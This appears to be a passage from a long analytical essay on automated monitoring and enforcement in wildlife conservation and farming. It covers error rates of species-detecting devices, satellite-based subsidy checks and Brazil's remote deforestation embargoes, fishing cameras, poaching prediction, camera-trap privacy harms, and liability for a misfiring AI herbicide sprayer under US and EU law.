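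The university put RangerBot's accuracy at 99.4%. As with the marten cameras, that figure is hard to interpret without the number of pictures that contained a starfish. If only one patch of reef in 200 holds a starfish, a 0.6% error rate on the empty patches would produce more false detections than there are starfish. Checking several frames in a row before injecting would remove some of these errors, but not those caused by a coral that looks like a starfish from every angle.

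Human approval of each target is far more practical with starfish than with cats, because starfish barely move. For COTSbot's first trial on the reef, the engineers planned to have a person verify every identification before the robot could inject. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so a robot working alone would have to surface or trail a cable to get approval. Alternatively, it could map the starfish on one dive and inject the approved ones on the next. The control programme on the reef has continued to depend on divers, and even a robot that only finds starfish for them would save much of their time.

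### Wrongful kills and deaths from inaction

One objection to letting a machine kill is that a person should first consider the particular animal and be able to hold back, as a marksman can on seeing a cat's collar. Most pest control has never met that standard. When a ranger scatters poison baits, nobody approves each death or identifies the animal that eats the bait. The Felixer is more selective than baiting but less selective than shooting.

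Doing nothing also kills animals. Australian researchers estimate that an average feral cat in the bush kills more than 700 mammals, birds and reptiles a year, some of them introduced pests such as mice. The balance for native animals is roughly

native animals saved = cats killed × native prey each would have taken − native animals killed by mistake.

If 20 cats die, and each would have killed 100 native animals in the following year, a deliberately low figure, the device would save 2,000 animals. Even at the highest error rate compatible with the South Australian trial, it would have fired wrongly about three times in 1,024 passes. This comparison strongly favours the device, even if other predators ate half the animals saved.

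The sum can go wrong because it treats all native animals as interchangeable. If quolls made only 40 passes during a test and the device ignored them all, the true error rate for quolls could still be as high as 7%. That rate could be disastrous for a population of 30 quolls that pass the devices every week. Cats poisoned with 1080 can take hours to die and have convulsions, so animal-welfare groups object to the poison even when it hits the right target. People who believe that each animal has a right not to be killed will reject the sum entirely, since the cats didn't choose to be in Australia. Most conservation managers accept some version of it, but that commits them to measuring whether native animals recover, because that recovery is the reason for killing the cats.

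Starfish are an easier case because they have no brain and are much less likely than a cat to suffer. The main harm from a mistake is damage to other life on the reef. If tests showed that stray injections did little lasting damage, a robot could reasonably work with less approval than a Felixer, even though its image model made more errors.

Lighter supervision of the Felixer would require separate evidence for each species and site. Managers could run each device in photograph-only mode until every vulnerable species had passed it several hundred times, with the passes spread over many individuals. If the device wrongly targeted none of 300 passes by a species, they could estimate its error rate for that species at below about 1%. They should require stronger evidence for very small populations. If a species is too rare to pass 300 times, managers should keep the devices out of its range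 or have someone continue to review the photographs daily. Native animals should then increase at sites with Felixers relative to similar sites randomly chosen to have none.

For collars, researchers could randomly assign cattle farms to daily in-person inspection or to remote monitoring with a visit whenever a collar reaches its pulse limit. They would compare injuries, how long distressed cows wait for help, and the pulses received by the worst-affected tenth of each herd. They would focus on that tenth because the average cow is already doing fairly well. If the remotely monitored animals fared no worse through a calving season and a few network failures, there would be little reason to require the user to be present when the fence goes live.

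## When monitoring leads to penalties: farm subsidies, logging, fishing and poaching

Cameras and satellites that monitor land and wildlife can also produce evidence against people. A farmer may lose a subsidy because of a satellite image, and a skipper may be fined because of footage from a camera on deck. Both can object, but an objection may come too late if the penalty has already taken effect.

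| Case | Signal | First person to review it | Possible penalty | When the accused can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU farm payments | Satellite images of a field over a season | An official, if the software can't settle the case | Smaller payment | Usually before the payment |
| Deforestation in Brazil | Map of cleared forest | Specialists who interpret the images | Ban on using the land | After the ban |
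| Fishing | Video from the deck | A reviewer on shore | Warning, audit costs or fine | Usually before a fine |
| Poaching | Map of predicted risk | Rangers on patrol | Arrest | After the arrest, in court |

### Satellite checks of farm payments

The EU pays farmers largely by the hectare, and inspectors traditionally visited about 5% of claimants a year. Since 2018, the national agencies that pay the money have been able to use images from the EU's Sentinel satellites instead, according to the European Court of Auditors. EU rules have required every member state to run a satellite monitoring system since 2023.

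A Sentinel-2 satellite photographs a field every few days, clouds permitting, in pixels 10 metres wide. Software then calculates how green the field is:

greenness = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

Healthy leaves reflect near-infrared light and absorb red. A crop that reflects 45% of the near-infrared and 5% of the red has a greenness score of 0.8, while bare soil that reflects 25% and 20% scores 0.11. Winter wheat is green in April and yellow by July, whereas maize turns green only in early summer. A classifier compares the season's greenness curve with the crop the farmer declared. In grassland, a sudden drop in greenness suggests mowing.

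The agencies label the software's result for each field green if it matches the farmer's claim, red if it contradicts the claim and yellow if it is inconclusive. For yellow results, an official looks at sharper images, asks the farmer for a photograph or sends an inspector. Farmers can generally correct a claim after a warning without a penalty.

That chance to respond is important because most farmers claim honestly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a million fields break the rules, and that the software flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag 9,000 fields correctly and 9,900 wrongly. The wrong flags would probably fall more often on small farms, because nearly every pixel in a strip 15 metres wide may also include part of a neighbour's crop.

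A farmer can answer a flag with a geotagged photograph, taken with an app that records the time and place. After farmers protested about paperwork, national representatives backed a proposal in July 2024 to make these photographs optional for member states (Agence Europe's *Aid controls, EU simplifies rules on geo-tagged photos*). A photograph is one of the quickest ways to disprove a wrong flag, so an agency that no longer requires them should still accept them.

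The EU's auditors have focused on how widely agencies use the technology. *EU Auditors look at new imaging technologies for monitoring the CAP* describes an audit of whether the European Commission and member states had promoted it, given that it could cut costs and allow checks on more farmers. The European Court of Auditors found slower progress in using it to monitor environmental and climate rules than payments by area. These findings don't show how often fields are wrongly flagged. Member states must assess the quality of their systems every year, and they could publish how many fields flagged red turned out to be compliant after the farmer replied.

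### Embargoes by satellite in Brazil

Brazil's environmental agency, IBAMA, can ban farming on illegally cleared land without visiting it. The environment ministry's letter to the Senate, *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima, 2026), includes IBAMA's account of how these embargoes work. Specialists interpret satellite images to map clearings for PRODES, a government monitoring programme more than 30 years old. IBAMA checks the clearings against permits and the land register, then groups those in a municipality into one collective embargo, which it announces by public notice. Owners can contest it afterwards with permits, photographs or evidence that the boundary is wrong.

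People already review images and databases before the embargo, but they do not hear from the owner, and requiring a "human in the loop" would not make them do so.

By law, an embargo covers only the illegally cleared area and spares subsistence farming, according to slides from Ibama (2025). But its effects can spread further. Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026) reports that embargoed areas can't receive bank loans, and that slaughterhouses and grain traders may stop buying from them. Ibama acknowledges that an embargo may affect credit if the property is small or if the bank's criteria lead to that result.

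Remote embargoes let a small staff cover a large area. IBAMA has about 750 inspectors nationwide, and its director of environmental protection, Jair Schmitt, told Mongabay that the agency issues around 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, half of them remotely. An inspector in the field averages two embargoes a day at a cost of about 50 reais ($10) a hectare, while one working remotely can issue up to ten a day at 3.54 reais a hectare.

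IBAMA says the method is accurate, citing a study of PRODES in the state of Mato Grosso in 2014. Overall accuracy was 94.5%, with 7% of clearings missed and 1.5% wrongly included. By the time of the letter, collective embargoes had covered parts of 3,830 properties in five states. If 1.5% of those were mistakes, about 57 owners would have faced an embargo over forest that was still standing. The study doesn't measure how often a permit was missing from a database or a boundary was in the wrong place. IBAMA also argues that it has embargoed under 2% of registered properties in every state, but a low rate of embargoes doesn't show that they are accurate.

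Farm-state politicians mainly object that IBAMA imposes embargoes before notifying owners or hearing their defence. In a text from the Senado Federal, senators complain that IBAMA embargoed more than 4,000 properties by public notice, without notifying each owner and often without a field check. On 20 May 2026 the lower house passed a bill that would ban embargoes based "exclusively" on remote detection and guarantee prior notice (Sampi's *Projeto que limita fiscalização do Ibama é aprovado na Câmara* (2026)). The bill's rapporteur, Marussa Boldrin, said that farmers wake up to find their land embargoed with no chance to defend themselves, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Câmara aprova projeto de lei que proíbe embargo ambiental*.

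IBAMA replies that an owner with advance notice could remove the timber and plant pasture before the ban began. Field visits are also dangerous. Mongabay's *Brazil Congress passes bill to bar use of Amazon deforestation satellite tool* (2026) describes how 30 people ambushed five agents in March 2025. Former environment minister Marina Silva compared the bill to requiring a police officer to hand over every speeding ticket in person. The comparison is fair as far as detecting violations goes, but drivers can usually contest a ticket before they pay, whereas an embargo takes effect at once.

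The bill went to a rapporteur on the Senate's justice committee on 18 August 2026 and must then pass the environment committee (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025*, 2026). A different Senate bill would create a national system for digital environmental evidence and require human supervision of decisions with legal effects. A committee approved it on 4 November (Senado Federal, *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental*, 2026). IBAMA's current procedure would violate the first bill but might satisfy the second, since officials already check each clearing.

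### A list that blocks loans

A new credit rule relies on satellite maps with less review. Before granting a subsidised farm loan, banks must check a ministry list of properties where PRODES has detected clearing since 31 July 2019. In the Amazon, the restriction applies to clearings of more than 6.25 hectares. Legal 500's *Regularidade ambiental como condição de crédito* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that an overlap between a property and a PRODES clearing does not by itself mean that anything illegal happened. The clearing may have had a permit, but the farmer has to produce the documents, and the bank has little reason to investigate.

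The rule took effect on 1 April 2026, but the government suspended it in May after farm groups complained. Agência Brasil's *CMN adia bloqueio ambiental no crédito rural para 2027* (2026) reports that the rule will return in January 2027 for the largest properties and in January 2028 for the smallest, and that farmers whom banks turned down can apply again.

Brazil's development bank already runs a similar check. It turned down more than 1.1 billion reais in loans between February 2023 and April 2026, after alerts on about 1% of applications (TNOnline's *BNDES veta R$ 1,1 bi em crédito para donos de terras*). The bank's figures don't include the number of false alerts.

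### Do the penalties reduce clearing?

Satellite-guided enforcement probably reduces deforestation, but the best evidence concerns fines that officers issued after visiting the site. *DETER-ing Deforestation* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses cloud cover as a natural experiment. Clouds block the view of DETER, the satellite system that sends officers rapid alerts of clearings, so cloudier places get fewer visits for reasons unrelated to the farmers. Each additional fine in a municipality reduced clearing the next year by about 5%.

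*Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments* (2026) re-analysed the data, accounting for the fact that cloudy places tend to stay cloudy from year to year. The estimate fell to about 3.6%, with a likely range of 2% to 7%, and the effect faded after about two years. The paper's most conservative test could not rule out zero effect. An agents' representative told Mongabay that offenders usually pay less than 5% of their fines, so much of the effect may come from the embargoes and seizures that accompany the fines.

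In *Farmer Networks and Forest Conservation in the Brazilian Amazon*, Mittelberg, Skidmore and Gibbs (2025) used cattle sales records to study the effects of embargoes. After an embargo, ranchers were 7.4 percentage points less likely to clear forest in a given year, and their trading partners were 1.6 points less likely. The embargoed ranchers also sold about 115 fewer cattle a year. The study included only 164 embargoed ranchers, and some of the drop in clearing may have happened anyway, since a rancher who has just cleared land has less reason to clear more. According to the paper, embargoes follow a field inspection.

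Embargoes have been much less successful at restoring forest. Silva, Vieira and colleagues (2022), in *Marked non-compliance with deforestation embargoes in the Brazilian Amazon*, examined satellite images of 1,289 areas embargoed between 2008 and 2017. Forest was recovering on 13.1% of them, and the rest were still pasture or cropland. Officials seldom returned to check, though they could do so cheaply by satellite.

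None of these studies isolates the effect of the remote embargoes that Congress is debating. Amazon deforestation has halved since the start of 2023, when the government began to use them more, but the government strengthened other enforcement at the same time.

### Cameras on fishing boats

Fishing boats work far from any inspector, and a crew that throws unwanted fish overboard may leave them out of the logbook. Electronic monitoring combines deck cameras with satellite positioning and sensors on the winch. When the winch starts to pull in a net or line, the system marks the footage as a haul. An image model can then find the moments when fish appear, so a reviewer on shore doesn't have to watch hours of empty deck.

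The reviewer compares the footage with the logbook, and fisheries officials decide what to do about a mismatch. In British Columbia's hook-and-line fishery, reviewers check a random 10% of hauls. If the logbook doesn't match, the skipper may have to pay for a review of the whole trip. This gives skippers a reason to keep honest records without treating the first discrepancy as an offence. From 2028, the EU will require cameras on vessels 18 metres or longer that pose a high risk of illegal discarding.

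A review of 10% of hauls usually misses occasional cheating. If a skipper misreports one of 50 hauls, a review of five chosen at random has a 10% chance of including it. If the skipper misreports ten, the chance of catching at least one rises to 69%. Software that examined every haul could do better if it identified the fish correctly.

In 2020 Tseng and Kuo, researchers in Taiwan, tested an image model on footage from longline boats, which bring fish aboard one at a time. It found about 98% of the fish in still frames and about 94% when it counted them across video. Fish are harder to count on a trawler, where hundreds may overlap on a conveyor belt. Moving a model to a new boat also causes the same problems with unfamiliar backgrounds as moving one to a new forest.

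As with camera-trap pictures, reviewers should also check some hauls at random, because the clips the software selects won't include the discards it missed. The cameras record the crew's working day as well, so access to the footage needs limits.

### Predicting where poachers will go

PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) predicts where rangers are likely to find snares. Milind Tambe's research group, then at the University of Southern California, trained it on patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. The model divides the park into one-kilometre squares and uses features such as past finds, animal numbers and the distance to roads and villages.

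Rangers overlook many snares, so their records are incomplete, and the model has to correct for this, as occupancy models do for animals that a camera misses. If 30% of squares contain snares and a short patrol spots them one time in five, rangers will report finds in only 6% of squares. An empty report from a short patrol should therefore carry less weight than one from a long patrol. Otherwise, rarely visited areas will look safe, and the model will keep recommending patrols in places where rangers have already found snares.

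In the first field test, rangers spent a month in two rarely patrolled areas that the model had picked. They found an elephant with its tusks cut off, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares. The test had no comparison areas. Shahrzad Gholami and colleagues then ran an eight-month test in 27 areas of nine square kilometres each, and published the results in 2017.

| Predicted risk | Areas | Distance patrolled | Signs of poaching | Signs per 100 km |
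|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 130 km | 15 | 11.6 |
| Low | 22 | 322 km | 4 | 1.2 |

The rate of poaching signs was about nine times as high where the model predicted high risk. But the published average and spread imply that 12 of the 15 signs came from one area and that three areas had none, so the result depends heavily on that one area. In a later test in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, rangers again found more poaching in high-risk blocks.

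The researchers later worked with Microsoft to build PAWS into SMART, patrol software used at more than a thousand protected areas. That figure includes every site that uses SMART, whether or not its rangers follow PAWS's predictions. The field tests measured what rangers found, but not whether fewer animals died.

A prediction about a square kilometre is not evidence against anyone in it. A patrol may meet someone lawfully gathering firewood there, and rangers who have just seen the area marked red may be quicker to suspect that person. The tests did not record whom patrols stopped or searched.

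### Women watched in Corbett

Sensors can harm people who have broken no rule. Trishant Simlai spent 14 months interviewing 270 local people, many of them women, at India's Corbett Tiger Reserve for research published with Chris Sandbrook in 2024. Women go into the forest to collect firewood and grass, and to talk and sing away from the men of their villages.

A camera trap meant for wildlife photographed an autistic woman relieving herself, and men who worked for the forest department shared the picture on local social media. Villagers destroyed camera traps in response. Women also reported that rangers flew drones over them to frighten them out of places where they had a right to be. Some were afraid to sing and talk as much near the cameras, although the noise helped to keep elephants and tigers away. A tiger later killed one of the women Simlai had interviewed, though the research can't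 establish that the cameras contributed to her death.

A more accurate species classifier would have made no difference, since people misused a correct picture. MegaDetector, the model that finds animals in camera-trap photographs, also detects people, so a project could use it to delete or blur pictures of people before human reviewers see them. The project would lose some evidence of poaching, but a park that wanted to keep that evidence could instead restrict access to one official and log every viewing, under rules agreed with local communities.

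Ammar and colleagues point out that microphones placed for wildlife can also detect gunshots and vehicles, and that animal-tracking devices may reveal human intruders. The British Bat Survey, by contrast, filters sound by frequency to record less human speech, and gets permission from landowners.

### Who benefits from automatic enforcement

The argument for automatic enforcement starts from how rarely authorities act without it. Mittelberg and colleagues cite an estimate that IBAMA responded to 1.3% of deforestation alerts in 2019–2020. When punishment is this rare, it depends on where inspectors happen to go, and farmers who obey the law compete with neighbours who clear land illegally without penalty.

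Satellites may also make bribery harder. An inspector alone on a ranch can accept money or give in to threats, whereas many people can check a public image. IBAMA publishes maps of the areas it embargoes. But corrupt officials can still add a false permit to a database, and Brazil's land register relies on owners' own declarations.

The main argument against it is that mistakes most harm the people who can least afford to correct them. The owner of a large ranch can hire a lawyer and a surveyor, while a smallholder may never read the public notice and may learn of the embargo only when a bank refuses a loan. Large landowners, some of whom want weaker enforcement, also use this argument, but it can still be true of their poorer neighbours.

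Brazil could fix part of this without slowing remote embargoes. IBAMA could phone or visit small owners as soon as it issues an embargo, and decide quickly when someone produces a permit. Owners could have a hearing before they are put on the credit list, since a two-week wait there would rarely lead to any forest loss.

### What appeals can and can't reveal

Appeal records mostly contain mistakes that affected people who were able to appeal. In the invented example below, 5% of embargoes are wrong regardless of farm size, and every justified appeal succeeds.

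| | Large farms | Small farms |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong embargoes | 10 | 40 |
| Share of wronged owners who appeal | 80% | 10% |
| Embargoes reversed | 8 | 4 |

The agency would reverse 12 of every 1,000 embargoes and might conclude that its error rate was 1.2%, when the true rate was 5%. It might also think that most of the mistakes affected large farms. To find the true rate, it would have to investigate a random sample of all embargoes, contested or not. Agencies should also publish data on appeals by farm size, including how long each appeal took and how much income the owner lost while waiting.

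Researchers could test the reviewers directly and cheaply by adding several hundred clearings they knew to be lawful to the cases officials examine, then stopping the process before any notice went out. If officials approved embargoes on most of these clearings, their review would be protecting almost nobody from wrongful embargoes. The same test would work for reviews of farm payments and fishing footage.

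A trial could then randomly assign each newly detected clearing to one of three procedures: an immediate embargo, an immediate embargo with a phone call and a field visit within 30 days, or ten days' notice before the embargo. Satellites would measure further clearing in all three groups, and independent inspectors would visit a sample of each. If owners who received notice cleared little more forest and the agency avoided many wrong embargoes, there would be a strong case for giving owners a hearing before an embargo. If many of them used the ten days to finish clearing, an immediate embargo with a prompt visit would be the better protection, as long as the visits reached small farms as quickly as large ones.

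## Who answers when a decision does harm?

When a satellite wrongly flags a farmer's land, the farmer at least knows which agency to appeal to. But someone whose crop dies because of a neighbour's machine may have to consider half a dozen possible defendants, each of whom can blame another.

In an invented case, a wheat farmer hires a contractor whose sprayer uses cameras to estimate how weedy each part of the field is and sets the herbicide dose to match. After a week of rain the wheat is unusually thick and dark, and the model misclassifies it as a dense patch of weeds. The machine applies twice the highest dose the label allows. A breeze carries some of the spray onto the neighbour's tomatoes and into a stream, where it kills the water plants. The neighbour loses €60,000 worth of tomatoes and an €800 kitchen garden, and pays €2,500 for medical treatment after breathing in the spray.

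### Six possible defendants

| Who | What they controlled | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | The choice of contractor and what to tell them | Didn't mention the tomatoes or the stream |
| Contractor | The machine, the day and the hour | Sprayed in too much wind, or ignored a dose warning |
| Adviser | The herbicide and the planned dose | Chose a product too risky to use beside tomatoes |
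| Machine maker | The sprayer's design and its limits | Built in no cap at the label's maximum dose |
| Software developer | The weed model | Never tested it on thick, wet wheat |
| Data supplier | The training photographs | Labelled wheat as weeds |

Several of them could be at fault at once. The cap was probably the cheapest precaution, because it would have worked however badly the model misread the field. But if the correct dose would still have drifted on the wind and ruined €24,000 worth of tomatoes, the model's mistake caused only the other €36,000 of the loss.

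Gardezi, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in farming*, discuss the difficulty of assigning responsibility as the "problem of many hands". A farmer who gets bad advice from a consultant knows whom to ask about it, but a recommendation on a phone may combine the work of several companies, and it can be hard to tell whose part failed. They give the example of a system that times fungicide spraying so that no residue remains on the produce at harvest. If residue does remain, the advice may have been wrong, or the farmer may have sprayed on the wrong day.

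### American law starts with the applicator

The US federal pesticide law (FIFRA) forbids using a registered pesticide in a way that conflicts with its label, so the contractor broke the law by applying a double dose. The law firm Jones Walker's *Cultivating Accountability In Agricultural AI* (2026) explains that the applicator still has this duty when following an AI recommendation. Because FIFRA generally allows doses below the label rate, a model's error exposes the applicator to a fine if the dose is too high, but leaves weeds alive if it is too low.

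FIFRA doesn't give the neighbour a right to sue, but state law usually does, through claims such as negligence, trespass and nuisance. Breaking the label's rules is strong evidence of negligence. The farmer may have to pay as well, because many state courts consider spraying so hazardous that a landowner who hires someone else to do it is still liable.

The neighbour could also sue the companies behind the machine. Courts traditionally kept standalone software outside product liability, the law on harm from defective products. Jones Walker cites two recent disputes in which judges let such claims proceed: *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over a teenager who died after using a chatbot, and the mass litigation over social media and adolescents. The judges considered how the software functioned, not whether it was a physical object. These rulings did not decide whether the companies were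 liable, and the Garcia case settled in January 2026 without a trial.

The neighbour has an easier case than the Garcia family did, because a sprayer is plainly a product and the weed model is part of it. Whether the model is itself a product would matter mainly if the developer sold it separately or the machine maker had gone bankrupt.

A useful precedent from farming didn't involve AI. In 2020 a jury awarded the Missouri peach grower Bill Bader $15 million in compensation from Monsanto and BASF for damage from the herbicide dicamba that drifted from other farms. The companies blamed farmers who had sprayed illegally. In 2022 an appeals court upheld the compensation but ordered a new trial on punitive damages. A sprayer maker could face a similar argument, since it can foresee that a busy contractor won't check every dose.

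Farm automation has also led to lawsuits over machines that allegedly didn't work as promised, rather than over harm to a neighbour. A class action by American dairy farmers over Lely's Astronaut A4 milking robot ended in a settlement. In 2025 an Idaho dealer sued Monarch, the company from the Californian tractor trial, alleging that its tractors could not drive themselves.

### Europe's new product liability rules

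The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and defines software as a product. It covers products first sold in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products first sold on 9 December under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

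A sprayer sold in 2025 therefore stays under the 1985 rules. If its maker releases a new weed model in 2027, the neighbour could argue that the model is a new product and comes under the new rules, and a court would have to decide.

Under the new directive, the neighbour must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. The maker is also responsible for software updates under its control, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

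The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim about complicated software. If the neighbour presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as the sprayer's dose records. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the sprayer was defective. Even with that evidence, the technology may be too complex for the neighbour to prove the case fully. Showing that a defect is likely can then be enough for the court to presume one. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

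However, the directive leaves out much of what a farm can lose, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The neighbour can't claim for the tomatoes, only for the garden and the medical treatment, which come to €3,300 of the €63,300 loss, or about 5%. For the rest, the neighbour would have to rely on national negligence or nuisance law, under which the contractor and the farmer are easier to sue. The American neighbour is better off on this point because US product liability generally covers damage to a commercial crop.

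The directive would change who pays if the spray seriously injured someone. The maker could not pay the victim less by arguing that the contractor should have noticed the dose, because another person's mistake does not lower the maker's liability. The developer of a defective model is liable alongside the maker. The data supplier's liability is less clear. The directive counts intangible items as components if they are built into a product, but a court would have to decide whether training photographs are part of the finished model.

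Farmers who change their own machines take on some of this risk. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A change to machinery is substantial only if it creates or increases a danger that calls for new protective measures. Retraining a weed detector on local weeds probably wouldn't qualify, but tampering with the sensor system that stops the machine when it detects a person might. Free software developed outside any business is exempt, so if a volunteer project's weed model fails, there may be no developer to sue under the directive.

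### What a remote supervisor can do

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive governs new machines. The regulation excludes tractors that come under the EU's separate tractor rules, but it covers machinery mounted on them.

It requires makers to design sprayers that put the chemical on the target and prevent drift, and to test each type. The operator must be able to monitor the spraying easily and stop it at once. The doubled dose alone wouldn't prove that the sprayer broke these rules, since the breeze could also have carried a correct dose across the boundary.

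If the sprayer had no driver, the regulation would call the person watching it from elsewhere a supervisor. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and alert them to danger. It must not run when this supervisory function is off. California's rule, by contrast, generally requires an operator at the controls.

The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe place, and must be able to see its working area, directly or through cameras, while doing so. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself. It must also either work in a protected enclosure or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles.

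So a supervisor who saw the dose double could stop the sprayer but could not use this function to correct the dose. It would be fair to blame them for ignoring a clear alert, but not for a wrong dose that the screen never showed.

### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, but doesn't decide who pays compensation. An amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed those duties and moved machinery, including farm machinery, to a part of the Act where most of them don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, such as law enforcement.

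An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component or a regulated product in its own right, and if the product is of a kind that an outside body must check before sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the amendment passed, include farm examples. A model that chooses where to spray may be a safety component, even if its purpose is to save chemicals, because it could endanger people nearby. Yield forecasting and irrigation planning normally are not safety components. The list of sensitive uses, set out in William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, has no category for farming or wildlife.

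The table applies these rules to systems like those in earlier sections. Most of the answers are interpretations, because the guidelines cover only a few of these cases.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned detector that stops a sprayer for people | Probably | Its purpose is safety, and the Machinery Regulation lists such detectors for stricter checks |
| Model that sets the herbicide dose | Unclear | An error could hurt people, but that list does not mention sprayers |
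| Yield forecasts and irrigation planning | Normally no | An error would not usually endanger anyone |
| Mastitis alerts and camera-trap classifiers | Probably not | They fit none of the sensitive uses |
| Maps of likely poaching | Probably not | They assess places, while the law-enforcement category mainly concerns people and evidence |
| Satellite checks of farm payments | Unclear | A farm subsidy may or may not count as an essential public benefit |

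The AI Act will therefore not require human oversight of most systems that farmers and ecologists use, even after 2028. For example, it will not require oversight of a system that lists cows with suspected mastitis, even if the list misses a fifth of sick cows and this harms the cows, the farmer and perhaps the milk buyer.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A learned model's behaviour depends on its training data and on the inputs it later receives, so nobody could have predicted, for example, that a model would misread a particular field after a week of rain. If nobody could foresee or control the mistake, the argument goes, it is unfair to blame anyone for it.

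For the sprayer, the argument relies on a stricter standard of foresight than responsibility usually requires. The developer only needed to predict that the model would misread some fields, not which ones. That was easy to predict because weed detectors are known to do much worse on unfamiliar fields. The maker could also control the result by capping the dose, without understanding the model.

The argument is stronger for a system that keeps learning from each farm's results after it is sold, and then fails in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. The new EU directive leaves part of this gap open, because a maker escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. Countries may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it.

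### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker.

The contractor fits this description fairly well. The dose varied along the boom as the machine moved, and no driver could have checked each change against the weeds below. Yet American pesticide law places responsibility on the contractor first. The contractor did control the decision to spray in that wind, though, and so bears some of the blame.

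Criminal and civil law can produce different outcomes for the same harm, as they did after an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify her as she crossed the road with a bicycle, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Uber had settled with members of the woman's family within weeks of the crash.

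A maker can also shift more blame onto the person overseeing a machine by sending more warnings. Dairy farmers leave most mastitis alerts unchecked because they lack the time, and a contractor with 60 warnings a day would probably do the same. After an accident, the maker could point to the one relevant warning. An injured person could respond by citing the Machinery Regulation, which directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

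### Assigning duties in advance

The usual reply to both arguments is that people can decide who will answer for a machine before anything goes wrong. Farmers have long had rules that establish who is liable even when nobody can foresee how the harm will happen. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the owner of livestock that stray onto a neighbour's land generally has to pay for the damage, whether or not the owner was careless.

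For the sprayer, each party could answer for what they control: the maker for any dose above the cap, the contractor for judging the wind and for the nozzles, the adviser for the choice of herbicide, and the farmer for warning the others about the tomatoes and the stream. Jones Walker recommends that farm businesses also settle beforehand which decisions software may make by itself, such as small adjustments to irrigation, and which need a person's approval, such as a map of chemical doses.

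This reply works well for compensation but less well for blame. A cattle owner who pays for trampled lettuce may have done nothing wrong, and the same is true of a maker that pays for an unforeseeable defect. People looking for someone who deserves punishment will sometimes find nobody. That seems tolerable when the harm is ruined tomatoes, but a family would find it harder to accept after a death.

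### Logs, contracts and insurance

A good log could settle much of the argument over the sprayer. It would record the pictures, the model's version, the dose it set, the dose the nozzles delivered, the wind, any warnings and what the contractor did. An investigator could then tell whether the model misread the field or a nozzle was worn. Darapaneni and colleagues call such a chain of records "decision–action lineage" and extend it from the source data to the effect of the action. The case of Wu, the Chinese sesame farmer, shows the problem with having fewer records, since nobody has publicly confirmed which app he took advice from.

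But a sprayer's log can't show how much herbicide reached the tomatoes or whether another farm sprayed that morning, so the neighbour also needs leaf samples, taken soon afterwards and at several distances from the boundary.

The Machinery Regulation's logging rules may not help much either. Makers of autonomous machines must enable a record of the data behind safety-related decisions and keep it for one year, and must keep a record of interventions and versions of safety software for five years. A dosing model that performs no safety function may need no decision record. Under the regulation, these logs exist "exclusively" to show national authorities that the machine complies. It is unclear whether a court could order a maker to give them to the neighbour under the product liability directive. The neighbour has three years to sue, so the decision record may be gone before the case begins.

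Companies can use contracts to divide the loss among themselves. The maker's contract with the developer might require the developer to repay any compensation the maker pays for harm caused by a faulty model. The EU directive lets the maker waive that right if the developer is a small firm, in which case the maker bears the loss. Neither company can use a contract to limit what an injured person can claim under the directive. Gardezi and colleagues warn that existing contracts between farmers and technology companies often do not make clear who is responsible for errors. A farmer who has signed one may find it harder to recover a loss than a neighbour who has not.

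Insurance makes it more likely that the neighbour gets paid, but American farm liability policies commonly exclude pollution, so farmers may need to buy separate cover for chemical drift. The neighbour's federal crop insurance won't pay for drift damage, because it covers natural causes such as hail and drought.

Insurers can price independent accidents if they have enough past claims. If one sprayer in 500 caused a €60,000 loss each year, the expected cost would be €120 a sprayer, and an insurer covering 10,000 sprayers would pay about €1.2 million a year. A faulty update that caused the same loss on a tenth of those sprayers would cost €60 million in one season. An insurer that fears this may cap its cover or exclude software faults, which would leave farmers uninsured against that risk. Jones Walker reports that commercial insurers are already pressing farmers to document their data more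 rigorously.

### Nobody owns the water plants

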